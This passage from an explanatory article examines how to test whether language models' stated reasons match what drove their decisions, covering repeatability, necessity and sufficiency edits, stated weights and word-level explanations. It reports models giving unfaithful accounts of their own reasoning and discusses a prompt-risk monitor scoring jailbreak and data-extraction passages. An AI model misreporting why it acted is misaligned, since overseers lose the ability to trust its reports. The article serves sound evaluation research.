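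Ten runs are enough to show whether an explanation varies, and they give 45 pairs to compare, but they are not ten independent opinions. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) asked a model to rate people's abilities from short descriptions and found that its ratings barely changed at temperatures from 0 to 2. The paper treats the remaining variation as noise around one fixed judgement, whereas differences between people reflect real differences in interpretation. So if the bank's model cites age in all ten runs, the employee knows that it reliably cites age, but has little more evidence that age mattered than after the first run.

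The tester should also check whether the decision itself repeats. If the model recommends Advisor 7 on one run and Advisor 3 on the next, its two explanations concern different decisions and need not match. It makes sense to score runs with the same decision separately from the rest, and to report how many there were.

### Agreement between models

Pawar and colleagues also compared different models' explanations for the same input. They scored how much the three cited features overlapped and, where two models shared at least two features, how closely the models agreed on their order.

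| Agreement between models | Advisor recommendation | Prompt-risk monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap | 0.676 | 0.729 |
| Order of shared features | 0.873 | 0.776 |

Compared with chance, the models agreed more in the advisor task than in the prompt-risk task, although the raw overlap was higher in the prompt-risk task. If the score is the share of the three features that two models have in common, random choices would average 0.17 in the advisor task, and the models agreed far more than that. In the prompt-risk task, random choices among the active risks would average between 0.75 and 1 on the same score. The models agreed slightly less than such random choices would, presumably because they sometimes cited a risk that the prompt didn't contain. Jaccard overlap would give different numbers, but the prompt-risk result would still be unimpressive.

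The advisor figure also overstates how much different models agree. Four of the eight "models" are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so six of the 28 pairs compare GPT-5.4 with itself. Those six had an average overlap of 0.827, which implies an average of about 0.63 for the other 22. The order scores exclude pairs of answers that share fewer than two features, which are the pairs that disagree most.

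Even strong agreement between models is weak evidence of faithfulness. Models are trained on much of the same text, including a lot of financial advice, and have probably picked up similar assumptions about what should matter in choosing an advisor. Each could answer "age, financial goals, investible assets" because those are sensible considerations, without any access to what drove its own choice. The explanations would then agree even if one model had chosen an advisor to match the client's assets and another had favoured the first advisor on the list.

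The prompt-risk results fit this worry. When jailbreak attempts (text meant to get round a model's safety rules) were present, models cited them more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the risk score more. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations may emphasise the risks that seem more critical. Shared beliefs can also be correct, as they seem to have been for the most-cited client fields.

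A researcher can test for shared beliefs by showing a second model the client's record and the recommendation and asking it to guess the reasons. If it names the same three fields as the first model, the first model's explanation contains only what an outsider could have supplied.

Low agreement between models can also mislead. In Bolla and colleagues' study of 15 pairs of models, the two models in a pair gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the overlap in the concepts they cited was only 0.088. Bolla and colleagues warn that models can agree on an answer without sharing the reasoning behind it. But each model's overlap with itself across repeated runs was also only 0.03 to 0.13, so most of the apparent disagreement could be variation within each model or in its wording. Comparisons between models should therefore also report each model's overlap with itself.

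### Stable but wrong

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows how large the gap between repeatability and correctness can be. The study tested answers rather than explanations, but answers have the advantage that they can be checked against a known reference. Riasat gave three models a table of statistics for 127 borderline genes and asked each model, ten times at temperature 0, to pick the 20 genes most likely to show a real difference between two kinds of tissue sample.

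| Model | Jaccard overlap between runs | Jaccard overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three models repeated their selection perfectly, so the repetition score was the same for the model that matched the reference and the one that shared no gene with it. GPT-5.2's low agreement with the reference is open to dispute, because the reference ranked genes by statistical significance alone, while the prompt specified both significance and the size of the difference. A reasonable selection could therefore differ from the reference. A clearer error came from a related ranking prompt, under which Claude listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table, and these invented names recurred from run to run.

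Riasat also found that stability under one prompt doesn't carry over to another. Gemini's selections overlapped by only 0.08 between a prompt that asked for a balance between the two criteria and one that put the size of the difference first. Some change was appropriate because the instructions differed, but Claude's selection didn't change at all.

Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the less faithful its explanation was, meaning that removing a concept it had cited changed the answer less often (a rank correlation of −0.466). They suggest that a consistent model may be relying on a stable shortcut. But part of the correlation could come from the test itself, because an answer that varies anyway will sometimes change after an edit that had no effect. If the bank's model recommends Advisor 7 on 70% of identical queries, it will pick someone else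 in 30% of trials even when the tester changes nothing. Anyone who edits a client's record to test a cited feature therefore needs to know how often the recommendation changes without an edit.

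## Testing a ranked feature list against the model's decisions

An employee can check a ranked list of field names by editing the fields. If the bank's model recommends Advisor 7 because of age, financial goals and business ownership, editing those fields should change the recommendation more often than editing the other 15, and editing age should change it most often. Pawar and colleagues checked lists like this against the decisions of eight model configurations. The lists matched the measurements better than random lists would have, but many left out a field that scored higher than one they included.

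### The procedure

In the advisor task, each model chose from the same 13 advisors for all 100 synthetic clients. In the prompt-risk monitoring task, each model scored the risk of 100 prompts from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages drawn from eight categories: personal information, requests for illegal advice, high-stakes contexts, jailbreak attempts, profanity, harmful requests, attempts to extract data, and social engineering.

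The eight configurations were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four reasoning effort settings (off, low, medium and high).

For each client or prompt, the test ran as follows:

1. The model made its decision and named the three features that had influenced it most, in order, from a fixed list.
2. The researchers changed one feature, left the rest alone and asked for a new decision in three separate trials.
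3. They restored that feature, removed the other changeable ones and ran three more trials.
4. They did the same for the other features, cited or not, and compared the results with the model's list.

Testing all 18 fields of one client this way takes 108 queries.

In the advisor task, the researchers changed a field by giving it a contrasting value, such as "no" instead of "yes". They removed the other fields by replacing their values with "UNKNOWN", although the model still saw all 13 advisors. In the monitoring task, they deleted risky passages and always kept the ordinary request.

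### The two scores

Each set of three trials gives one score. The necessity score uses the trials in which the researchers changed the feature, and the sufficiency score uses those in which they kept it and removed the others:

> necessity score = trials in which the decision changed ÷ valid trials
>
> sufficiency score = trials in which the decision stayed the same ÷ valid trials

With three valid trials, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In the monitoring task, any change in the risk score counts, so a drop from 5 to 4 counts as much as a drop from 5 to 1.

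Here are some invented results for the client with the printing firm. The model originally recommended Advisor 7, and each number in the lists is the advisor it chose in one trial.

| Field | After changing it | Necessity | With only this field known | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (cited first) | 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 7, 2, 2 | 1/3 |
| Financial goals (cited second) | 3, 3, 7 | 2/3 | 7, 7, 7 | 1 |
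| Business owner (cited third) | 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Investible assets (uncited) | 7, 5, 7 | 1/3 | 7, 7, 2 | 2/3 |

The model ranked its three reasons correctly by necessity, but by sufficiency, financial goals should have come before age. It also left out investible assets, which scored higher than business ownership on both measures. In the terms used by Luo (2026) in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, the list is incomplete because it omits investible assets, which influenced the decision, and unsound because it cites business ownership, which did not.

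### Reasons that hide each other

A field can score zero on necessity and still be a true reason, as with the rule that sent clients to Advisor 3 if they were young or wealthy. Suppose the model recommends Advisor 7 to anyone who is near retirement or wants a retirement income. This client meets both conditions, so each field scores zero because the other condition still holds. The sufficiency test detects both fields, because either one alone is enough to restore the recommendation of Advisor 7.

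Other rules give other patterns. The scores below apply to each field in the rule, for a client who meets every condition.

| The model recommends Advisor 7 if the client | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| is near retirement or wants a retirement income | 0 | 1 |
| is near retirement and wants a retirement income | 1 | 0 |
| meets any two of three conditions: near retirement, wants a retirement income, owns a business | 0 | 0 |

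Under the last rule, all three fields fail both tests even though only they affected the decision. Failing both tests is therefore good evidence that a stated reason did not affect the decision, but it is not proof.

The "or" case is an example of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither throw as a cause. Mueller is writing about components of neural networks, but the same logic applies to fields in a record. The remedy is to change several fields at once. Eighteen fields form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, so testing every combination would take many model runs, and it would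 make sense to start with the three overlapping wealth fields.

The sufficiency score can also mislead because the model must recommend an advisor even when almost all of the client's fields are blank. If it usually recommends Advisor 7 for a blank record, every field will look sufficient for Advisor 7. A tester can check for this by blanking all 18 fields. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) builds a similar baseline into its measure of sufficiency by comparing how often the output changes when one feature stays fixed with how often it changes when every feature may vary.

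*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines sufficiency differently, as the probability that introducing the cause would produce the effect in cases where both are absent. For the bank, that would mean taking younger clients who did not get Advisor 7, changing their age to 58 and counting how many then do. This tests whether age can bring about the recommendation for other clients, whereas Pawar and colleagues test whether age can preserve it when the rest of one client's record is missing. Pawar and colleagues' necessity score is much closer to Tian and Pearl's, since both start from a case in which the feature and the decision are present.

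There is also no neutral way to remove the rest of the record. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of alternative inputs and insufficient under another. The 17 removed fields could be marked unknown or filled with other clients' details, and age might preserve the recommendation in one case but not the other.

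### How well the order matched

Pawar and colleagues compared each model's order with the measured one using Spearman's rank correlation. For three features with no ties, the formula is:

> ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ 4

It can take only four values.

| Measured order compared with the stated order | ρ | Chance under random ordering |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 in 6 |
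| Two neighbours swapped | 0.5 | 2 in 6 |
| First feature moved to last place, or last to first | −0.5 | 2 in 6 |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 in 6 |

If two of the three scores tie, ρ can also be 0 or about ±0.87. These are the averages for each configuration:

| Configuration | Advisors, necessity | Advisors, sufficiency | Monitoring, necessity | Monitoring, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
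| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

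Random ordering would average 0, so a score of 0.35 shows that the stated order carries some information, but not enough to rely on much for a single client. A model would average 0.35 if, for example, it got the whole order right in 35% of responses, swapped two neighbours in another 35%, scored −0.5 in 25% and reversed the order in 5%. Guessing gets the whole order right 17% of the time.

The averages also count GPT-5.4 four times. Counting each of the five models once lowers the advisor correlation for sufficiency from 0.354 to 0.304 and barely changes the other three correlations.

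The researchers leave a response out of these averages when all three cited features have the same score, because the correlation is then undefined. This removes some of the best explanations, where changing any cited field always changed the recommendation, and some of the worst, where changing a cited field never did.

No single ranking could have matched both scores well in the advisor task, because the two scores often ranked the features differently. The correlation between them was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, compared with 0.38 to 0.87 in the monitoring task. The prompt mentioned both criteria but asked for one ranking, so a model that tried to balance them could do worse on each.

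The study's most impressive correlation is for fields rather than individual responses. Across the 18 client fields, how often models cited a field had a correlation of 0.903 with its average necessity and 0.808 with its average sufficiency. Models evidently cite the fields that tend to matter, but this does not show that they cite the fields that mattered for a particular client. A model that named the same three fields for every client, the three most influential overall, would score about 0.65 on this measure.

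### Stronger fields that the lists left out

Pawar and colleagues counted an omission whenever the highest-scoring feature that a response did not cite scored strictly higher than the lowest-scoring feature it did cite.

| Task | Omissions by necessity | Omissions by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Prompt-risk monitoring | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The advisor figures look bad partly because the test is demanding. It compares the highest-ranked of the 15 uncited fields with the lowest-ranked of the three cited ones. With no ties, a model that chose its three fields at random would name the top three in only one of 816 responses, so its omission rate would be almost 100%, far higher than the rates of the models tested.

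Noise also raises the rate of reported omissions. Suppose every cited field changes the recommendation in 70% of trials and every uncited field in only 20%, with all trials independent. Every list is then correct. But with only three trials per field, the lowest-scoring of the three cited fields will score 1/3 or less in 52% of responses by chance. Each uncited field has a 10% chance of scoring 2/3 or more, and with 15 of them, at least one will do so in 81% of responses. Over all combinations of scores, the test would wrongly report an omission in 48% of responses. Thirty trials per field would reduce that to well under 1%.

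#### Why temperature zero matters

The example assumes that repeated trials are independent, but at temperature 0 they mostly aren't. The model gives its most probable answer each time, so three trials on the same altered record will usually agree, especially since an advisor's name is much shorter than the 102 tokens over which all of Thinking Machines' responses matched. Most scores will be 0 or 1, and random variation between trials will explain less of the omission rate than in the example.

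Temperature 0 creates a different error, though. Suppose Advisors 3 and 7 are the only candidates, and the model gives Advisor 3 a probability of 0.55 after a change of age and 0.45 after a change of education. The two fields have nearly the same influence, but at temperature 0 age scores 1 and education scores 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test where this kind of rounding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating the questions does not reduce this variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

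A tester would learn more from trying three different ages than from trying the same new age three times. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* measures a feature's necessity in roughly this way, by generating several alternatives in which only that feature has changed and counting how many change the output.

The study's report that every configuration ran at temperature 0 is also doubtful. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only with reasoning switched off, and returns an error otherwise. The researchers' interface may have dropped the setting for the low, medium and high reasoning configurations. *M-GATE* did this for models that do not accept temperature 0, and kept the "temperature 0" label with an asterisk. Sonnet 5 may have ignored the setting too. For those configurations, the example with independent trials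 could be closer to what happened.

#### How large the omissions were

In the advisor task, the first, second and third cited fields had average necessity scores of 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482. The best uncited field averaged 0.698, just below the first cited field and above the other two. Its average sufficiency score, 0.492, was higher than that of any cited position.

If every score were 0 or 1 and fields varied independently, the necessity averages would imply that at least one cited field made no difference in 79% of responses, and that at least one uncited field made a difference in 70%. Both would happen in about 55% of responses, close to the reported 57.6%. So an employee who reads three field names should expect that one of them may not have affected the recommendation, and that an unlisted field could also have changed it.

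Pawar and colleagues also compared the average score of the first two or three cited fields with the average score of the same number of top uncited fields.

| Advisor task | Cited | Best uncited |
|---|---|---|
| Two fields, necessity | 0.640 | 0.617 |
| Two fields, sufficiency | 0.323 | 0.345 |
| Three fields, necessity | 0.584 | 0.561 |
| Three fields, sufficiency | 0.264 | 0.261 |

The two best uncited fields beat the first two cited ones on sufficiency, and the other differences are tiny. But the comparison favors the uncited fields, because the researchers picked them for having the highest scores, and their averages include any good luck that raised those scores. A fairer comparison would choose the uncited fields with one set of trials and score them with another. In the pilot where GPT-5.4 ranked all 18 fields, its top three had higher average scores than the fields it ranked fourth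 to sixth, which suggests that the cited fields are better than typical uncited ones.

#### Reasoning effort

More reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's omissions when the researchers measured them by sufficiency.

| Reasoning effort | Advisor omissions | Monitoring omissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% |
| Low | 60% | 12% |
| Medium | 48% | 9% |
| High | 40% | 3% |

With 100 clients or prompts per figure, the overall fall is much too large to be sampling error, though a single step such as 48% to 40% could be. That 8-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points by the standard formula for comparing two independent percentages. Miller recommends a more precise formula when both models answer the same questions.

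It is less clear that reasoning helped the model choose its reasons. More reasoning may also have changed what the model did with nearly blank records. If it returned to Advisor 7 less often, more fields would tie at zero. Ties don't count as omissions, so the omission rate could fall even if the lists got no better. The temperature may also have changed between no reasoning and low reasoning.

The order of the cited features did not improve steadily with more effort. In the advisor task, the correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort and then fell to 0.353. In the monitoring task, high effort gave the fewest omissions but the worst feature order of the four settings on both scores.

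Other models also show that one model can be better than another at choosing features but worse at ordering them. In the advisor task, Opus 4.6 had fewer omissions than Sonnet 5, whether measured by necessity (51% against 64%) or by sufficiency (52% against 76%), but Sonnet 5's order matched the measurements better. The bank would have to decide whether leaving out a reason is worse than ranking it in the wrong place.

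### Why monitoring had fewer omissions

The lower omission rates in monitoring don't show that models explain risk scores more faithfully than recommendations. When a prompt contains only three risks, an omission is possible only if the model cites a risk that isn't there, which scores zero. These prompts still count in the total.

A prompt with four risks leaves at most one uncited, unless the model again names an absent risk. If no scores tied, a model that chose three of the four at random would leave out a risk stronger than one it cited 75% of the time. If half of the prompts had four risks, its omission rate over all prompts would be 37.5%, so the reported 25.8% for necessity may not be far below the rate expected from guessing. Noise also has less effect when only one feature is uncited. With the earlier example's probabilities (70% for cited features and 20% for uncited ones), a single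 uncited feature would produce a false omission in 9% of responses, compared with 48% for 15 uncited fields.

The rate for sufficiency was only 8.9% partly because one risky passage rarely reproduced the exact score of a prompt that had contained three or four. Nearly every feature therefore scored zero, and few could score strictly higher than another. Average sufficiency was 0.042 for the risk ranked third and 0.112 for the best uncited risk.

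The averages for uncited risks also come only from prompts where a model left a risk out. This makes it hard to interpret an odd result from the pilot, where GPT-5.4's fourth-ranked risk had an average necessity of 0.667 and its third-ranked risk only 0.202. The fourth-ranked risk's average necessity and its average sufficiency of 0.389 match 12 and 7 successes in 18 trials, so both may come from as few as six responses.

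### The risk that models cited too often

When a risk was present, models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but jailbreak attempts scored below harmful requests and requests for illegal advice on both necessity and sufficiency. Across the eight risks, citation frequency had a correlation of 0.690 with necessity and 0.500 with sufficiency. Both are well below the advisor figures, though eight points are too few for a precise estimate.

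Differences in how often models cited each risk come mainly from the prompts with four risks, where the model has to leave one out. "Cited most often" therefore mainly means that models rarely left out the jailbreak attempt, and they may still have ranked it third.

The upper limit of the risk scale could explain part of the gap. If a harmful request already scores a 5, deleting the jailbreak attempt doesn't change the score, however much weight the model gives the attempt. But the limit can't easily explain the lower sufficiency scores, because that test had removed the other risks. The bias towards serious-sounding risks that Pawar and colleagues suggest therefore remains a possible explanation.

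Such a bias would matter to someone who uses the explanations to run a monitoring system. If "jailbreak attempt" keeps appearing in the logs, they might work on detecting jailbreaks, even though the risk scores might depend much more on how the model treats harmful requests.

### How the choice of edit changes the scores

A necessity score depends on what replaces the original value. Pawar and colleagues compared their usual edits with two alternatives, using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

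Replacing a client's field with "UNKNOWN" gave lower scores than replacing it with a contrasting value, but the scores fell from the first cited field to the third in both cases:

| Advisor task, average necessity | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting value | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| "UNKNOWN" | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |

The researchers prefer a contrasting value because a missing field may itself affect the recommendation. That seems right for the bank, whose real records are presumably complete. But their method barely changes values near the middle of an ordered scale, because it replaces each value with the one equally far from the other end. The youngest age band becomes the oldest, while a rating of 5 out of 10 becomes 6, and the middle band on a scale with an odd number of bands stays the same. A field can therefore get a low necessity score only because this client's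 value is near the middle of the scale.

They also tried similar values, such as the neighbouring age band. In the advisor task, the average necessity of the first cited field fell from 0.573 to 0.412. (This comparison used different clients from the one above, so the contrast scores differ.) A small edit still changed the recommendation about four times in ten. Some clients may be close to a threshold, or the model may have been undecided between two advisors. The researchers left yes/no fields unchanged because these have no similar value, so any changes in those trials would show how often the recommendation changes without an edit.

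In the monitoring task, a similar value was another passage with the same kind of risk, and a contrasting value was a passage with a different kind. The average necessity of the first cited risk was 0.706 with a contrasting passage and 0.311 with a similar one. With similar passages, average necessity was almost the same for all three positions in the ranking, at 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307.

Those last scores are surprisingly high, given that the edit kept every category of risk in the prompt. The model still gave a different risk score in almost a third of trials, perhaps because the new passage was milder or harsher, or because the score was borderline. In the main experiment, deleting the third cited risk changed the score in only 22% of trials. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and prompts, but it suggests that a third-place risk can affect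 the score less than the choice of words does.

*ICE* (2026), which tests explanations that highlight words in a text, found that the choice of edit could shift measured faithfulness by up to 44 percentage points. It also compared explanations with random baselines and classed 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words as "anti-faithful". It recommends using at least two kinds of edit, including a random baseline, and treating disagreement between edits as real uncertainty about the explanation. The bank's random baseline could be three field names drawn at random for each client and scored the same way as the model's own list.

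### Faithfulness under the fixed list only

Pawar and colleagues measured faithfulness only for explanations that used the fixed feature names. They compared the fixed and free vocabularies only on stability.

The study therefore does not show whether a fixed list makes explanations more or less faithful. Free-vocabulary explanations of the same recommendations might omit a stronger field in 30% of responses or in 80%. Measuring this would require turning the free-form reasons into edits and running the same tests on them.

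## Testing numerical weights, listed words and edited inputs

The employee can learn from a ranked list that age counted for more than business ownership, but not by how much. She could ask the bank's model for numbers and might get "age 60, financial goals 30, business owner 10". She could also ask which words in a client's letter determined the recommendation, or have the model edit the record until it would recommend another advisor. She can check all of these answers against the model's decisions, but even the best possible explanation would fail some of the checks most of the time.

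### Weights with a known right answer

Stated weights are hard to check because nobody knows the true ones. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by training models to have preferences that the researchers had chosen. They made up 100 shoppers, each with one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The shopper took the option with the higher score:

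> score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x is an attribute's value on a common scale and w is its weight. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +20 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise alike. A large condo with high ceilings (0.9 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) scores 18 − 48 = −30. A small one with low ceilings (0.3 and 0.2) scores 6 − 12 = −6, so Macbeth chooses the small one.

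Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. The test then had three steps:

1. Each model made 50 new choices for every shopper, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates had correlations of 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the intended weights, so the models had learned the preferences well.
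2. In separate sessions, each model saw a pair of options and reported how heavily it had weighted each attribute, without stating its choice. The researchers averaged ten reports per shopper.
3. They compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.

| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, which had never seen the shoppers' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
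| The same model after more training, on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. By contrast, a model that explains an ordinary choice of condo by its size and light may only know what most people like. The models also couldn't infer the weights by rereading their choices, because they chose and reported in separate sessions. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the weights in use, which is evidence against the possibility that the trained models were just guessing from ordinary tastes they had kept through the training, since the original models had the same tastes.

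For the last row of the table, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Memorised answers therefore don't explain the improvement.

A model can reach a correlation of 0.54 without reporting the size of any weight. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, reporting only whether each is positive or negative gives a correlation of 0.87 when every answer is right, and 0.54 when 81% are right. However, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation. For comparison, the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

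#### Preferences the models already had

In a third experiment, the models made choices for 100 new shoppers whose preferences they had not been taught. Training on accurate reports about the original shoppers raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is the most useful one for the bank because its model also has preferences that nobody set deliberately.

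It is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights are no longer random. A model that chooses a quiet vacuum cleaner because people dislike noise can report that noise matters for the same reason. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. An untrained model might give noise a weight of 70 to mean that noise was important, when the regression gives −70 because the model avoided noise. Examples with many negative weights would correct this error without improving the model's access to its own preferences.

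Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected at all. Training on a shopper's choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models to describe the preferences behind those choices.

The bank could run a similar test without training anything. It would have the model choose between two advisors for many varied clients. The bank would then use regression to estimate the weights behind those choices and compare them with the weights the model stated. As with ranked reasons, a second model's guesses would show how much of the match came from common sense.

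Even an accurate weight doesn't explain a particular choice. If two condos have equally high ceilings, ceiling height doesn't affect the choice between them, however much the buyer cares about it.

### Two studies of financial decisions

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three small open-weight models 21 fields of data about each loan and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full. They measured each field's influence with SHAP, a post-hoc attribution method that starts from typical values, substitutes the applicant's real values one field at a time and records how far the prediction moves. Because the order of the fields affects the result, SHAP averages over several orders. This took about 440 queries for each of 250 loans.

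A separate prompt, which didn't describe any applicant, named a single field and asked whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. A model could therefore answer from general knowledge of lending, without knowing how it had scored anyone. The answer also can't explain an individual decision. For example, a high ratio of debt to income may count against applicants in general, but it isn't why a lender refused someone with hardly any debt.

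AlMarri and colleagues compared these general answers with the SHAP results for two fields:

| Field | Models' answers | SHAP results |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | All three: more debt makes repayment less likely | Agreed for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For Gemma 2 9B, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment |
| Loan sub-grade (a credit rating from A1 to G5) | All three: a worse rating makes repayment less likely | Agreed for all three |

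This single mismatch in six comparisons is weak support for the abstract's conclusion that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP. The debt ratio also had little influence on Gemma's predictions, averaging 0.019, compared with 0.079 for the loan's main grade. Still, the mismatch shows that a general question can produce a misleading answer, since Gemma answered as a banker would while its predictions moved the other way.

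Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) asked about individual cases in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. Gemma 2 9B read *Wall Street Journal* articles and predicted whether each would raise or lower one of 14 economic quantities, such as employment. In response to another prompt, it chose the relevant topics from a list and divided 100 points among them.

The researchers compared the points with measurements from inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal state into many concepts. They sorted 7,278 of these concepts into 46 economic topics. They calculated each concept's contribution to a prediction by multiplying how active the concept was by how sensitive the prediction was to it.

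The two accounts agreed only in part. For four of the 14 quantities, the correlation between points and contributions was not statistically significant:

- spending by state and local governments
- investment in housing
- the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills
- the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds

With 46 topics, a correlation of about 0.3 is significant at the 5% level, so a significant correlation can still be weak. Chen and colleagues call the result a "stark disconnect" in their abstract, but in their detailed discussion they describe partial agreement and call even that remarkable.

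The comparison is hard to interpret in either direction. It uses averages over the whole period, so a model that gave every article the same points could score well. The researchers also averaged the contributions within each month before dropping their signs, so a topic that pushed half of a month's forecasts up and half down would seem to have no influence. Finally, the internal measurements came from a prompt that allowed only a one-letter forecast, while the points came from a prompt in which the model listed its topics before forecasting. The model may not have reached its answer the same way both times.

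Changing a topic inside the model would be a more direct test, and Chen and colleagues did this for one error. Given a short description of a housing crisis, the model predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise because nervous investors would buy the bills, but such buying lowers the rate. They then strengthened a concept linked to quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy, and the model predicted a fall. Weakening each topic in turn and counting the changed forecasts would test the 100 points much as necessity scores test a list of fields.

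### Listing words, blanking them out and rewriting the text

When the input is running text, a model can point to its reasons in at least three formats. Take a tweet that a model has labelled negative, "I hate waking up early":

- **Listing:** the model names the most important word, "hate", and the tester blanks it out.
- **Blanking:** the model returns the tweet with that word already blanked out.
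- **Rewriting:** the model edits the tweet so that its own label would change, for example to "I love waking up early".

In each case, the tester gives the altered text to the model in a new session and checks the label. In the original session, the model might give the opposite label only because the tester had already asked for it.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this check on five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The best format depended on the model and the task. On film reviews, rewriting did best for Llama 2, listing for Mistral and blanking for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's rewrites worked only on film reviews, while its word lists worked only on two other tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

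They let the models use as many words as they liked. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, allowed only one. They tested two Tulu 2 models, which are versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and scored each format by the share of explanations that changed the label. They then trained the models on explanations built around the most influential word in each text, which they had found by search. These are the 13B model's scores before and after training:

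| Task | Listing | Blanking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.303 → 0.595 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.243 → 0.192 |
| What is a headline about? | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.149 → 0.265 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Before training, each task had a different highest-scoring format, which fits what Madsen and colleagues found. Training helped in seven of the nine cases. A control model trained on the correct labels for the same tasks often barely improved or got worse, so the benefit came from the example explanations.

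The scores exclude answers that broke the rules, for instance by blanking two words. Doi and colleagues count these as failures to follow instructions rather than evidence of unfaithfulness. That is reasonable, but the untrained models broke the rules so often that the formats' scores come from very different sets of tweets. The last column below instead counts a broken rule as a failure.

| Untrained 13B model, 5,000 tweets | Answers that followed the rules | Label changed, among those | Label changed, among all 5,000 |
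|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | 4,618 | 14.0% | 12.9% |
| Blanking | 1,291 | 11.0% | 2.8% |
| Rewriting | 1,072 | 30.3% | 6.5% |

Rewriting tweets scores twice as high as listing words when only valid answers count, but half as high when all answers do. The first comparison is more useful for studying faithfulness, although the 1,072 tweets the model rewrote by the rules may be unusually easy. The second matters more to someone who needs a usable explanation for every tweet.

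### Why a good explanation can have a low score

The listing score would be low even if the model always named the best possible word, so a score of 0.140 does not mean that 86% of the explanations were wrong.

Doi and colleagues found the most influential word in each text by blanking the words one at a time. The influence of a word w is the drop in the probability of the model's original label:

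> influence of w = P(original label | full text) − P(original label | text without w)

Blanking the word with the largest influence in each of 1,000 tweets changed the label in only 34.2% of cases for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model.

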